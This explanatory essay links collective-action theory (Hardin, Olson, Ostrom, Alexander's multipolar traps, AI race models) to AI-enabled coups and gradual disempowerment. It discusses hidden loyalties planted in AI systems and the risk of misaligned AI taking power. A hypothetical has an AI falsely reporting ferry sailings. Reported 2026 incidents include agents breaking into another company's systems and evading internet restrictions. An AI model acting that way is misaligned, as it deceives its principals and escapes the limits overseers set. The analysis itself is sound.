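Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe something faster and deliberate in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Like Kulveit and colleagues, they start from a dictator's dependence on other people. In August 1991, for example, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. AI could remove this obstacle in three ways:

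- Leaders could staff an army or a ministry with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
- Someone could build hidden loyalties into systems that others then use, as when a developer supplies a government with AI that secretly serves the developer.
- A few people could get exclusive use of AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks.

Davidson and colleagues think the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that a coup could succeed even in an established democracy. Their scenario requires far less automation than the intelligence curse does, because a plotter has to replace only the people whose refusal could stop the coup. This could happen while most citizens still had jobs. But the scenario requires AI that is exceptionally capable in a few fields, and rivals who lack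 comparable AI or fail to use it in time.

### Leggett's corporate machine

In *Feeding the Beast*, Dominic Leggett (2021) argues that corporate capitalism may already be a superintelligence with the wrong goal, something most writers imagine as a future invention. He defines a computer as anything that turns inputs into outputs by rules, so a market counts as one even though people carry out its steps. He argues that the rules of corporate markets produce a single goal, the highest return on capital. Limited liability means that investors can lose no more than they put in, so most of them care only about the return. Company law obliges managers to put shareholders first, and anyone who pushes for something else, including the chief executive, risks losing their job. Competition then gives the most capital to the firms that are most ruthless about ignoring other outcomes.

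The blog Quiet Babylon suggested something similar in 2013, in *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations*. It added that the pursuit of profit may have been aligned with human welfare for a long time before the two separated.

In Leggett's theory, the chief executive is a replaceable part, so the megamachine has no pharaoh. His theory is hard to reconcile with Galbraith's, in which managers settle for a safe profit instead of maximising returns for shareholders. Leggett overstates the legal pressure, at least in the United States, where courts usually leave business decisions to directors' judgement. He also overlooks executives whom shareholders can't dismiss, such as Zuckerberg, who kept his job after spending tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while many investors objected. Leggett's description fits a company with scattered shareholders and strong rivals much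 better than it fits Meta. Davis (2021), in *Whose Singularity?*, reverses the relation between companies and AI by treating AI as a tool that corporations use to become the main authority in society.

### A board that always says yes

Suppose a shipping company has nine directors and an AI system that plans its routes, prices, loans and hiring. Last year the system made 300 proposals, and the board approved them all.

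The record proves little by itself, because directors who had checked 300 good proposals would also approve them all. Compliant boards also predate AI. A reviewer of Galbraith in The New York Review of Books thought it widely accepted that top managers usually choose the board, not the reverse. AI changes who prepares the proposals. Each one used to pass through dozens of specialists, any of whom could object, delay it or talk to a journalist. If the company no longer employs them, somebody or something else takes over the power that Galbraith attributed to them.

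On one reading, no person inherits control. The directors can't check the system's reasoning, and rivals use similar systems, so a director who votes against a proposal costs the company money and loses her seat. The shareholders who replace her also follow AI advice. On the other reading, the founder made the important decision before any of the 300 votes, when he told the system to keep him in charge whatever else it did. The system's supplier might also have given it a hidden loyalty, in which case neither the founder nor the board is in control.

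The founder could learn a lot about who is in control by ordering something unprofitable, such as keeping a ferry to a small island that the system would close. If the ferry keeps running and he keeps his position, he is in control, and the loss on the ferry shows how much that control costs him. If it keeps running but he loses the company to a cheaper rival, competition determines what the company does. If the system reports sailings that never took place, he has lost control of the system itself. Wealth is a much poorer guide, because someone can grow rich from a company he can't direct.

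Researchers could apply the same idea to many firms by checking whether a company's conduct changes when its leader does. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed American executives who moved between large firms, and found in 2003 that part of each firm's investment and borrowing policy changed with the executive, so people at the top had some freedom then. If the effect shrank as firms adopted AI, that would support the view that nobody is in control, although it could also mean that leaders were all taking the same good advice.

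The ferry test can miss a case that Winner's reverse adaptation helps to explain. A founder who takes all his advice from the system may come to agree that the ferry is pointless and never give the order, and he would still feel entirely in control.

### How one could become the other

A seizure of power by a few people could end with nobody in charge. When *AI-enabled coups* appeared on LessWrong, a commenter argued that anyone attempting such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power. The plotter has to trust the AI to carry out the seizure, and he can't easily have people monitor it because he is getting rid of those who might resist. The argument applies most strongly to a plotter in a hurry. A ruler with years to test his AI systems, and several that could check one another, would run a smaller risk.

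Unplanned drift could also end with one person in control. Suppose a country lets AI take over its army and civil service to save money, and no one plans a coup. The officials who might have refused an illegal order are gone, and whoever has the authority to instruct the systems can use it alone. Drago and Laine accordingly allow for anything from a slowly falling share of income for workers to "an immediate and outright coup". On this view, drift removes a major obstacle to seizing power, so evidence of drift today doesn't rule out a later takeover by one person.

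### Remedies that conflict

People who fear a coup want to spread AI widely. Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies audit their most advanced systems for secret loyalties and share them with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. Drago and Laine want decentralised technology that keeps ordinary people economically useful. They also want more democratic institutions, but they doubt that institutions alone would hold.

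Someone who fears competition has reason to be wary of spreading powerful AI more widely, because more holders usually means more rivals and so more pressure to give up human decisions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation. But an authority strong enough to slow every AI company would be very useful to anyone plotting to seize power. Drago discussed this tension between centralised safety and democratisation in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025).

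The older critics disagreed about remedies too. Mumford wanted to cut the whole system back until people could intervene in it again, and quoted the astronaut John Glenn, who survived a failure of his capsule's automatic controls by steering it himself. Marcuse hoped instead for complete automation of necessary work, which he thought could free people from the machinery and give them time to live as they chose. But he also observed that as production needs less human labour, the opposition loses political power, so workers would be weakest just when they had to insist on sharing the benefits.

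The conflict is less severe if common rules don't require common ownership. Thousands of banks compete under the same limits on how much they may lend against their capital, and an AI rule could likewise require many competing companies to keep people involved in certain decisions. A regulator would still have to enforce the rule, probably with AI. The advice of Davidson and colleagues would then apply to the regulator too, which should buy its systems from more than one supplier and employ enough people who could refuse an order.

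## The tragedy of the commons and the theory of collective action

In the 1960s, the American ecologist Garrett Hardin and the American economist Mancur Olson explained how people who each act sensibly can bring about a result that none of them wants. The usual remedy for this trap is a limit that binds every competitor at once, such as the rules on how much banks may lend. Hardin and Olson assumed only that people weigh their own gains and losses, whereas Ellul thought people go along with technique because they believe in efficiency.

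### Hardin's pasture

Hardin's essay "The Tragedy of the Commons" appeared in *Science* in December 1968. He asked readers to imagine a pasture open to everyone, where each herder decides whether to add another animal. The herder keeps the whole value of the new animal, but it eats grass that all the animals need. If *n* herders have herds of equal size, that herder bears only 1/*n* of the damage.

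Hardin took the example from William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford economist, who asked in lectures published in 1833 why cattle on a common were so "puny and stunted". Lloyd answered that a man who overstocks his own field gains nothing, because the new cattle eat what his old cattle would have eaten, whereas on a common most of what they eat would have gone to other people's cattle (quoted in Simon Fairlie's history of enclosure in the British magazine *The Land*, 2009). Lloyd used the pasture only as a simile in a discussion of child labour, as Wolloch (2018) notes in *Before the Tragedy of the Commons*.

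Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each animal is worth £200 minus £1 for every animal grazing there. If each herder keeps ten animals, the 100 animals are worth £100 apiece, and each herder's share is £1,000. No other number of animals would have a higher total value. If one herder adds an eleventh animal, the value of each animal falls to £99. He gains £99 from the new animal and loses £1 on each of his other ten, so he is £89 better off. The other nine herders lose £90 between them.

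The others can do the same sum, so they add animals too:

| Animals per herder | All animals | Value of each animal | Each herder's total | Gain to one herder from adding one more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | £100 | £1,000 | £89 |
| 12 | 120 | £80 | £960 | £67 |
| 14 | 140 | £60 | £840 | £45 |
| 16 | 160 | £40 | £640 | £23 |
| 18 | 180 | £20 | £360 | £1 |

At 18 animals each, the herders have lost almost two thirds of their wealth, and none of them can recover it alone. A herder who cut back to ten animals would have £280 instead of £360, while each neighbour gained £144. If overgrazing also harms next year's grass, taking another £20 off the value of every animal, the pasture fails and all 180 animals are worth nothing.

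That last step is a separate assumption. Fairlie objects that a sensible herder would put his money elsewhere once the return on cattle fell far enough, and in the table the herders do stop adding animals at about 180. Hardin's arithmetic shows that they will be poor, but it leads to ruin only if the grass can't recover.

### Why better grass would not help

Hardin called this a problem with no technical solution, meaning that better science could not solve it without some change in people's values or morality. He compared it to noughts and crosses, in which no technique guarantees a win against an opponent who understands the game. Fertiliser that let the pasture feed twice as many animals would double each herder's wealth. But the herders would increase the herd to about 360 animals, and each would still have only 36 per cent of the wealth he could have had.

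Hardin also rejected appeals to conscience. His later encyclopedia article, *Tragedy of the Commons*, describes selfish herders gaining at the expense of restrained ones, some of whom then give up and take what they can. His remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Taxes are the ordinary example. Few people enjoy paying them, but most accept that voluntary payment would reward those who paid nothing.

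Hardin mainly wanted to apply his argument to population. He argued that a welfare state lets parents pass on part of the cost of their children, so people would have to give up the freedom to have as many as they liked. He was wrong about the need for coercion. Women worldwide had about five children each when he wrote and now have little more than two, and in most countries governments didn't force the change. Parents pay much of the cost of a child themselves, so their payoffs differ from those of the herders on Hardin's pasture, and they chose smaller families as that cost rose.

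### Olson's three kinds of group

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that a self-interested member of a large group will leave others to work for a shared benefit, such as a lower tax or a higher wage, unless someone compels or specially rewards him. Many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would organise to pursue it. Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", according to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom in *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms*.

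A member will provide the benefit alone only if

*F* × *V* > *C*

where *V* is its value to the whole group, *F* is the member's share of that value and *C* is the cost. Olson distinguished three kinds of group by what happens when members apply this rule.

In a **privileged group**, at least one member gains enough from a shared good to pay its full cost alone. Suppose a street lamp costs £600 and would bring £900 of extra business to a hotel and £300 to each of two shops. The hotel buys the lamp and is £300 better off, and the shops get the light for free. Olson called this a tendency for the small to exploit the great.

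In an **intermediate group**, no member gains enough to pay the whole bill alone, but the members are few enough to notice what each one does. If the street has three equal shops that would gain £500 each, none will pay £600 alone. Each would be £300 better off if they split the bill, and they would know at once who had refused, but they may still fail to agree.

A **latent group** is so large that nobody notices whether a particular member contributes. Suppose 1,000 farmers each pay £100 a year because of a tax that a £20,000 campaign would abolish. If they all gave £20, each would save £100 a year. But if each pound spent removes a proportional part of the tax, one farmer's £20 cuts the group's total bill by £100 a year and his own by only 10p. Each farmer therefore keeps his money, and the campaign raises nothing.

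Olson thought latent groups succeed only if they offer what he called selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish people who don't. A farmers' association might sell cheap insurance to members only. Trade unions often made membership compulsory, and Olson noted that American workers who rarely attended union meetings voted for this by huge majorities. They wanted the union to be strong but wouldn't have given it their time unless others had to contribute too.

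Group size matters less than Olson's terms suggest. The political scientist Russell Hardin, who was not related to Garrett, pointed out that a large group can also be privileged. If one of the 1,000 farmers owned enough land to save £25,000, he would pay for the whole campaign.

### Two games with different remedies

Game theorists reduce such problems to two players. In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Ben each decide whether to limit their herds. Anna's income comes first in each cell:

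| | Ben limits his herd | Ben overgrazes |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna limits her herd** | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| **Anna overgrazes** | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

If Ben limits his herd, Anna earns 12 by overgrazing and 10 by limiting hers. If he overgrazes, she earns 6 by overgrazing too and 4 by limiting hers. Overgrazing earns her 2 more whatever he does, so trusting him to limit his herd wouldn't change her choice. The same is true for Ben, so both overgraze and earn 6 each, when they could have earned 10 each by limiting their herds.

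The stag hunt comes from a story that Jean-Jacques Rousseau told in 1755. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can leave to catch a hare alone:

| | Ben hunts the stag | Ben hunts a hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna hunts the stag** | 10, 10 | 0, 6 |
| **Anna hunts a hare** | 6, 0 | 6, 6 |

Anna now has no reason to leave unless she doubts that Ben will stay. If *p* is the probability that he will stay, she expects 10*p* from the stag and 6 from the hare, so she should stay whenever *p* is above 60 per cent.

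In the stag hunt, a promise, or a chance to see what the other hunter is doing, can be enough to get both hunters to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma a promise alone is not enough, because Anna gains by breaking it even if she is sure that Ben will keep his. Somebody has to change the payoffs. A fine of 3 for overgrazing would work, since each of them would then earn more by limiting the herd whatever the other did. The distinction also matters for AI laboratories and states, which may race because they distrust one another or because they would gain by racing even if a rival held back.

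Repetition can turn the first game into something like the second. Suppose each herder limits the herd until the other cheats, then overgrazes in every later season. Anna would gain 2 by cheating today but lose 4 in each later season, so she does better by limiting her herd if the chance of another season is always above one in three. Overgrazing is also still stable, since neither herder gains by stopping alone. The result therefore depends again on what each expects the other to do.

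### Ostrom's reply

In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) found that communities had often avoided the overuse Hardin predicted without government control or private ownership. Users had managed the pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems she described for generations, some for centuries. Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, adopted a rule in 1517 that no one could send more cows to the shared summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by looking at a neighbour's hay, and the official who caught offenders kept half the fine.

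According to the theory, such rules should not exist. Everyone benefits from a good rule, including people who did nothing to make it, so writing and enforcing rules are also collective action problems. People who can't cooperate to limit grazing should not be able to cooperate on these either.

Ostrom at first looked for specific rules that the successful communities shared and found none. She then identified eight more general features, which she called design principles. Ingram and Hong (2009), in *Property Rights and Land Policies*, published her later account of them:

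1. Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
2. Rules fit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and they answer to the users or are users themselves.
5. Penalties start small and rise with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply nearby.
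7. Governments don't challenge the users' right to organise.
8. Where the resource is part of a larger system, small organisations work within larger ones.

The small first penalties puzzled Ostrom, who had studied policing for 15 years and knew the standard economic view that a punishment deters only if it exceeds what the offender expects to gain. The first fine in these communities was often far too low for that. She concluded that it worked by showing the offender that others had noticed and showing everyone else that cheats get caught, so they could go on obeying without feeling like fools. This makes sense if people resemble the stag hunters, who cooperate as long as they expect others to. A small fine would not stop someone in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

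Experiments also count against the prediction that people will give nothing to a common fund. In many one-off games where theory predicts this, players gave on average between 40 and 60 per cent of the amount that would have been best for the group. In laboratory versions of the commons, anonymous players who couldn't communicate overused the resource, as Hardin would expect, but players who could talk face to face did not.

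The evidence for the eight principles is good but limited. Ostrom's student Michael Cox examined 33 studies that tested them. Of these, 24 supported the principles moderately or strongly and five were negative. Most of the studies compared existing communities, so a community might have good monitors because its members already trusted one another. Imposing the principles from outside can also fail. Officials drew clear boundaries for the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala, but a survey of one farming community beside it found that almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve.

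Other researchers complained that Ostrom's list leaves out factors that help a community to organise, such as small numbers, similar interests, active leaders and dependence on the resource. She accepted that these matter, but said her principles explain why some arrangements last once people have made them. A large group of strangers with little in common may never make one.

### Open access and managed commons

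Historians raised a more basic objection, that Hardin's pasture was not a commons in the English sense. Buck (1985) points out in *No Tragedy on the Commons* that only people who had inherited or received a right could graze animals on a medieval common. Farmers met at the manor court to plan the coming months and punish those who took too much. Some villages practised "stinting", which limited each herder to a fixed number of animals. But Buck also lists widespread abuse of the rules among the reasons the system declined.

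*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Feeny, Berkes and colleagues, 1990), a review published 22 years after Hardin's essay, separated open access, where anyone may take what they like, from property held by a community, a private owner or the state. Its evidence supports Hardin on open access. For example, whalers depleted whale stocks in the open ocean. But communities usually succeeded in keeping outsiders away, and lobster fishermen in Maine still defended their territories even though Americans strongly believe in free access.

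Hardin's remedies could also create the problem he feared. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 because officials were alarmed by deforestation. Villagers lost control of nearby woods, which the state couldn't guard, so many cut what they could before someone else did. Deforestation accelerated, and in 1976 the government began experimenting with returning forests to communities. Private ownership failed in a similar way in American oilfields. Where the law gave oil to whoever pumped it out, neighbouring landowners raced to drain the same underground pool.

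In the 1990s Hardin conceded that he should have called his essay "The Tragedy of the *Unmanaged* Commons". He thereby dropped the claim that sharing a resource inevitably destroys it, but his argument still applies wherever nobody can exclude users or make rules for them. In his encyclopedia article he added that shame keeps members working in the communal colonies of the Hutterites, a Christian group, only while a colony has fewer than about 150 people. The larger irrigation systems Ostrom studied show that layers of organisation can extend cooperation well beyond that number. The atmosphere, however, has billions of users and no authority like a manor court to regulate them.

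### What the players still want

Hardin's herders always want good grass, so with 18 animals each they would all vote for a limit of ten, which would raise each one's wealth from £360 to £1,000. Olson's workers voted for a similar constraint when they made union membership compulsory. In Ellul's account and in Winner's reverse adaptation, people come to want what the method provides, so they would have little reason to vote for a limit. Such a herder would judge his success by the size of his herd and would not mind if the cattle were thin.

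When harm comes from people's incentives rather than their aims, new rules can end it. In the 1980s governments were worried about the ozone layer, but a country that banned the chemicals destroying it would have lost business to countries that did not. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed its members to cutting production together and restricted their trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. Countries have since stopped making nearly all of these chemicals. It helped that a few companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. Governments also say they want a stable climate, but they have not agreed on comparable penalties for burning coal and oil, which would cost them far more to give up.

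## Multipolar traps, "Moloch" and the race to build AI

Hardin's herders could at least vote for a limit, but Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, described competition that can also eliminate the people who would vote for one. He called this pattern a multipolar trap. Everyone is competing for one thing, such as profit or territory, and somebody finds that he can get more of it by giving up something else that people value, such as leisure or clean water. Those who copy him outcompete those who refuse. Once everyone has made the sacrifice, nobody has an advantage over the others, and they have all lost what they gave up.

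### Three of Alexander's traps

In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each farm earns $1,000 a month, minus $1 for every farm that pollutes the water, so if they all pollute, none earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. A farmer who switches his off earns $999 while the others drop to $699, so one farmer after another switches his filter off.

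In another example, rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time on art. They multiply until food runs short. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and raises more young than the others. After some generations no rat makes art, even if no rat ever changed its mind about it.

The strangest example is an imaginary country with two rules. Citizens must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day, and they must kill anyone who breaks a rule, criticises one or fails to enforce one. Everybody, including the leaders, hates the system, but each person obeys because they expect the others to enforce it. Alexander took the idea of a dystopia without a dictator from Nick Bostrom.

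These traps need different remedies. The fish farmers need somebody who can fine polluters. The rats need a limit on births that binds every sect, because a sect that limits itself alone will die out. The citizens only need to learn that the others hate the rules too. A critic of the essay pointed out that they could start by telling relatives who would never kill them, and then tell their friends. This would work because nobody gains from the shocks. Talking wouldn't be enough for the fish farmers, because each would still save $299 a month by polluting.

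The essay's title comes from Ginsberg's *Howl* (1956), in which the poet blames Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, for destroying people's minds. Many readers take Ginsberg's Moloch to be capitalism. Alexander thought this too narrow, since arms races and evolution follow the same pattern. He didn't believe in a demon, but he thought that imagining the system as a person makes it easier to see that no person is running it.

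The name also lumps together problems that have little in common. Alexander first pictured Moloch while looking down at Las Vegas, and he partly blamed the city's existence on a quirk in how brains respond to rewards. But gamblers are not trapped by competition with one another, because any of them could stop without falling behind the rest.

### What has held the traps back

Alexander asked why life isn't much worse if such traps are so common, and gave four reasons, one of which is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the floor of the deep sea, the first animals to find it have more food than they can eat, so they don't have to fight until others arrive. He thought people today live in a similar period of plenty, which lets them pursue art and philosophy.

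Physical limits also help. A slave owner who starves his slaves gets less work from them, so even a cruel owner has a reason to feed them.

Alexander called the third restraint utility maximisation, meaning that competitors often win by giving people what they want. His example is a coffee plantation in Ethiopia. The owner can't let quality fall too far, or Americans will stop buying, and he can't cut wages too far, or Ethiopians will stop working for him. The last restraint is coordination. Governments make laws and punish people who break them, and students do something similar when they shun a classmate who cheats.

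Alexander expected technology to weaken all four. Machines don't need sleep, so the physical limit on overwork disappears. Software workers could copy themselves until they had used up every spare computer, ending the period of plenty. The plantation might use a pesticide that poisons its customers without their knowing, or buy a robot that picks coffee more cheaply than people do. Eleven years later, Kulveit and colleagues based their account of the economy on the same dependence on workers and customers, and also used coffee as an example. Alexander was less sure about coordination, because the internet helps people to organise, but he feared payment systems that no government could stop and a superintelligence stronger than everyone else put together.

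History so far supports what Alexander says about the robot much better than what he says about plenty. Since 1800 the world's population has grown about eightfold, yet the average person is more than ten times richer because production grew faster. His prediction about plenty depends on workers that can multiply as fast as production, which people can't do but software perhaps could.

He relied here on what Bostrom called multipolar scenarios in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which many powerful AI systems compete and none dominates. If owners can copy a digital worker cheaply, wages fall towards the cost of running one more copy. Bostrom compared human workers to horses, whose numbers in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million in the early 1950s. In his bleakest case, competition removes even consciousness because maintaining it uses resources, and a rich, busy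 economy continues without any conscious beings to benefit from it.

### The gardener

For Alexander the opposite of a trap is a garden, where one gardener decides what grows. He considered monarchy, since a king who has already won has no need to compete, but he admitted that even a well-run kingdom must compete with its neighbours. He concluded that the gardener must have no rivals anywhere. His candidate was a superintelligence that shares human values and is far enough ahead to prevent any competitor from arising. This was also his answer to the philosopher Nick Land, who would let the competition continue.

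Bostrom calls a world order coordinated well enough to avoid such traps a "singleton". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that Alexander accepts a substantial risk of a Stalin by choosing one. He also questions the premise, because how badly goodness does in competition and how readily very intelligent machines would coordinate are both empirical questions. Everyday life offers evidence against Alexander, since honesty can be an advantage in competition as well as a sacrifice. A merchant known for keeping promises, for example, gets credit on better terms than a cheat.

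Alexander's remedy also creates a new trap. If the first superintelligence settles everything permanently, every group that trusts itself more than its rivals has a reason to build one first, even if that means taking less care.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had already modelled such a race. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, restate the model with these variables:

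- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, meaning how quickly it could build the AI if it took no precautions. It lies anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- *s* is the team's safety, from 0 to 1, which is the probability that its AI would not cause a disaster.
- *e* is enmity, from 0 to 1. It measures how bad a rival's victory would be for a team compared with a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Winning safely is worth 1, seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − *e*, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

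Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is 0.1 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If both took every precaution, the leader would win and the follower would get a payoff of 0.5. But the follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, for a payoff of almost 0.9. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the follower can then cut its safety again.

They stop when the follower no longer gains by winning. If the leader's safety is *s*, the follower can draw level only by reducing its own to *s* − 0.1. Victory would then be worth *s* − 0.1 to the follower and defeat 0.5*s*. These are equal when *s* is 0.2, so the race ends with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. In general

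*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is the leader's lead, and safety is complete once the lead is as large as the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 the risk would be 40 per cent, and with a lead of 0.5 there would be none.

More teams make the race more dangerous because the best two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ, the average lead is μ/(*n* + 1). The formula that Bova and colleagues give for the average risk of disaster produces these figures:

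| Teams | μ = 1, enmity 1 | μ = 1, enmity 0.5 | μ = 3, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 42% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 91% | 82% | 73% |

The last column has lower risks because a larger μ makes differences in skill matter more than differences in caution. Nobody knows the real values of μ or *e*, so only the direction of change is informative.

These results depend heavily on enmity. Armstrong and colleagues had in mind a disaster that destroys all the value of the technology, and perhaps humanity too. An enmity of 0.5 means that a team considers a rival's safe success half as bad as that. Somebody who thought clearly about extinction would probably choose a much lower figure, and in the worked case an enmity of 0.1 removes the risk entirely. But the model assumes that teams know how dangerous their own work is. A team that wrongly believes its system is safe will cut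 precautions whatever its enmity, and the most optimistic team has an advantage in the race.

### Whether knowing more helps

*Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another, a result its abstract calls surprising. In the two-team race with μ and enmity both at 1, if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning and can't tell whether a little less caution would win the race. The best choice for both is a safety of 0.5, so the risk is 50 per cent. If they know both capabilities, the average risk rises to 67 per cent, because teams with similar capabilities compete fiercely.

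Despite that average, information helps in some races. In about a quarter of cases the leader is more than 0.5 ahead, and knowing this lets it take more care than it otherwise would. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds the same two opposing effects in a later model, where rivals compete less if they learn that they are far apart but cut corners if they learn that they are close. It also finds that races are generally more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. The *ai race* reference page on the EA Forum, a website for the effective altruism movement, notes that writers sometimes cite AI races as an example of an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information.

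### Would a bigger disaster stop the race?

Economists usually advise delay when an investment is irreversible and might go badly wrong. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this advice can fail in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. If coming second is bad enough and the catastrophe would hit everyone, players race as though there were no risk, however large it is. The reasoning is that holding back doesn't protect a player from a catastrophe caused by a rival.

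This holds only if a player's own racing adds little to the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it adds a lot, because hurrying leaves less time for caution and makes opponents more likely to race. The paper rejects the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma. If the paper is right, a government may gain by slowing down even without a treaty, provided its rival would also rather not race. The disagreement is about facts that each government must guess, mainly how far its rival would respond to restraint.

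### Sharing the winnings

Bova and colleagues studied one way to change the incentives, the windfall clause that Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020. Companies that adopt the clause promise to give away a large share of any enormous profits from AI. Losing the race then matters less, because part of the winner's gains goes to causes that the losers also value.

If the winner gives away a share τ, and the companies regard those donations as *d* times as bad as a disaster, the clause multiplies enmity by

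(1 − τ) / (1 − τ*d*)

If the winner in the worked case gives away 80 per cent and *d* is 0.25, enmity falls to a quarter of its old value, from 0.5 to 0.125. The leader's safety therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.8, and the risk of disaster falls from 80 to 20 per cent.

Bova and colleagues suggest a contract that takes effect once everyone has signed, because companies would join only if their rivals did. They find that companies gain most from it when the race is most dangerous. But it would be hard to enforce, since a company that won such a race might be powerful enough to ignore a court.

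### The production web

In the race model, people die because somebody built a faulty system, but Andrew Critch's story of the production web doesn't require one. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), Critch imagines software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. It works so well that managers let it run their staff, and companies gradually replace everybody up to the chief executive. Automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the others, so they increasingly trade among themselves. Firms in mining, property, construction, energy and manufacturing eventually supply one another with everything they need.

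Workers leave with generous payments, and for a while people are richer. But each company tries to produce more within its own industry, and nobody can follow what the web of companies is doing as a whole. The web slowly uses up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that leads to the same result whoever carries out the steps. If one company refused to automate, another would take its customers. *TASRA* (2023), by Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, classifies large-scale risks from AI partly by who is responsible. The production web is one of its examples of diffusion of responsibility, in which many people contribute to a harm and none is clearly accountable.

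Critch's story explains how companies come to depend on automation more convincingly than why nobody intervenes. Construction firms need building permits, factories need a connection to the electricity grid, and people would notice a shortage of water long before they ran out of oxygen. For the web to be fatal, governments must also have lost the ability or the will to intervene. The story depends on a loss of political influence like the one in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which competition between companies can't cause alone.

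### Altruism and small numbers

The critic who objected to Alexander's shock country thought that many traps disappear if people are 95 per cent selfish instead of completely selfish. That much altruism is not enough in the fish farm example. A farmer who switches off his filter saves $300, loses $1 himself and costs his neighbours $999 between them. If he values a neighbour's dollar at five cents, their loss counts as about $50 to him, so he still pollutes. He would have to value it at about 30 cents to keep the filter on. Slight altruism would be enough if the filter cost less than $50, so it solves problems that harm many people only when each person can fix their part cheaply.

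The critic's other suggestion works better for the farmers. They could sign a contract that binds them only if everyone signs, and a court could fine anyone who broke it. Each would then choose between earning nothing and earning $700.

A little altruism has more effect in the race model, because caring about what happens to the world if a rival wins amounts to lower enmity. Rivals can also join forces. Peter Thiel recalls in *Zero to One* (2014) that many people at PayPal worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's X.com, until the two companies merged in 2000. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to AGI first and shared OpenAI's values and concern for safety. But OpenAI would decide whether a project met these conditions.

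Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, so they ought to find it easier to cooperate than a thousand farmers do. In Olson's terms they are an intermediate group, small enough for each member to notice what the others do. They can all see when a rival releases a model, but they can't easily see how carefully the rival trained it, which an agreement on safety would need to cover. Repetition may help them less than it helps herders, because a herder who cheats has to face his neighbours next season, while a company that expects to win the race for good may not care about future rounds. Even with only two teams, the race model gives a 67 per cent risk when μ and enmity are both 1.

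### Pauses and pledges in 2026

A policy change at Anthropic provides a partial test of the race model. In 2023 the company promised to pause development if its safeguards fell short of what its models required. It rewrote that policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This closely fits the model, in which a team can take full precautions without losing only if it is far enough ahead. The change does not show that Anthropic's models became less safe, though.

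OpenAI's conduct fits less well. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. It also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. It did this without waiting for its rivals to do the same, which a company in a strict trap would not do.

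But the harm in these cases was easy to trace. OpenAI could expect lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, so caution was partly in its own interest, and Alexander's third restraint still applied. The trap should be strongest where everyone shares the danger and nobody can say who caused it. A two-week pause is also a much smaller sacrifice than a year's delay.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately but made the other two proposals conditional on what others did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about the pace and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk also endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide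 slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security.

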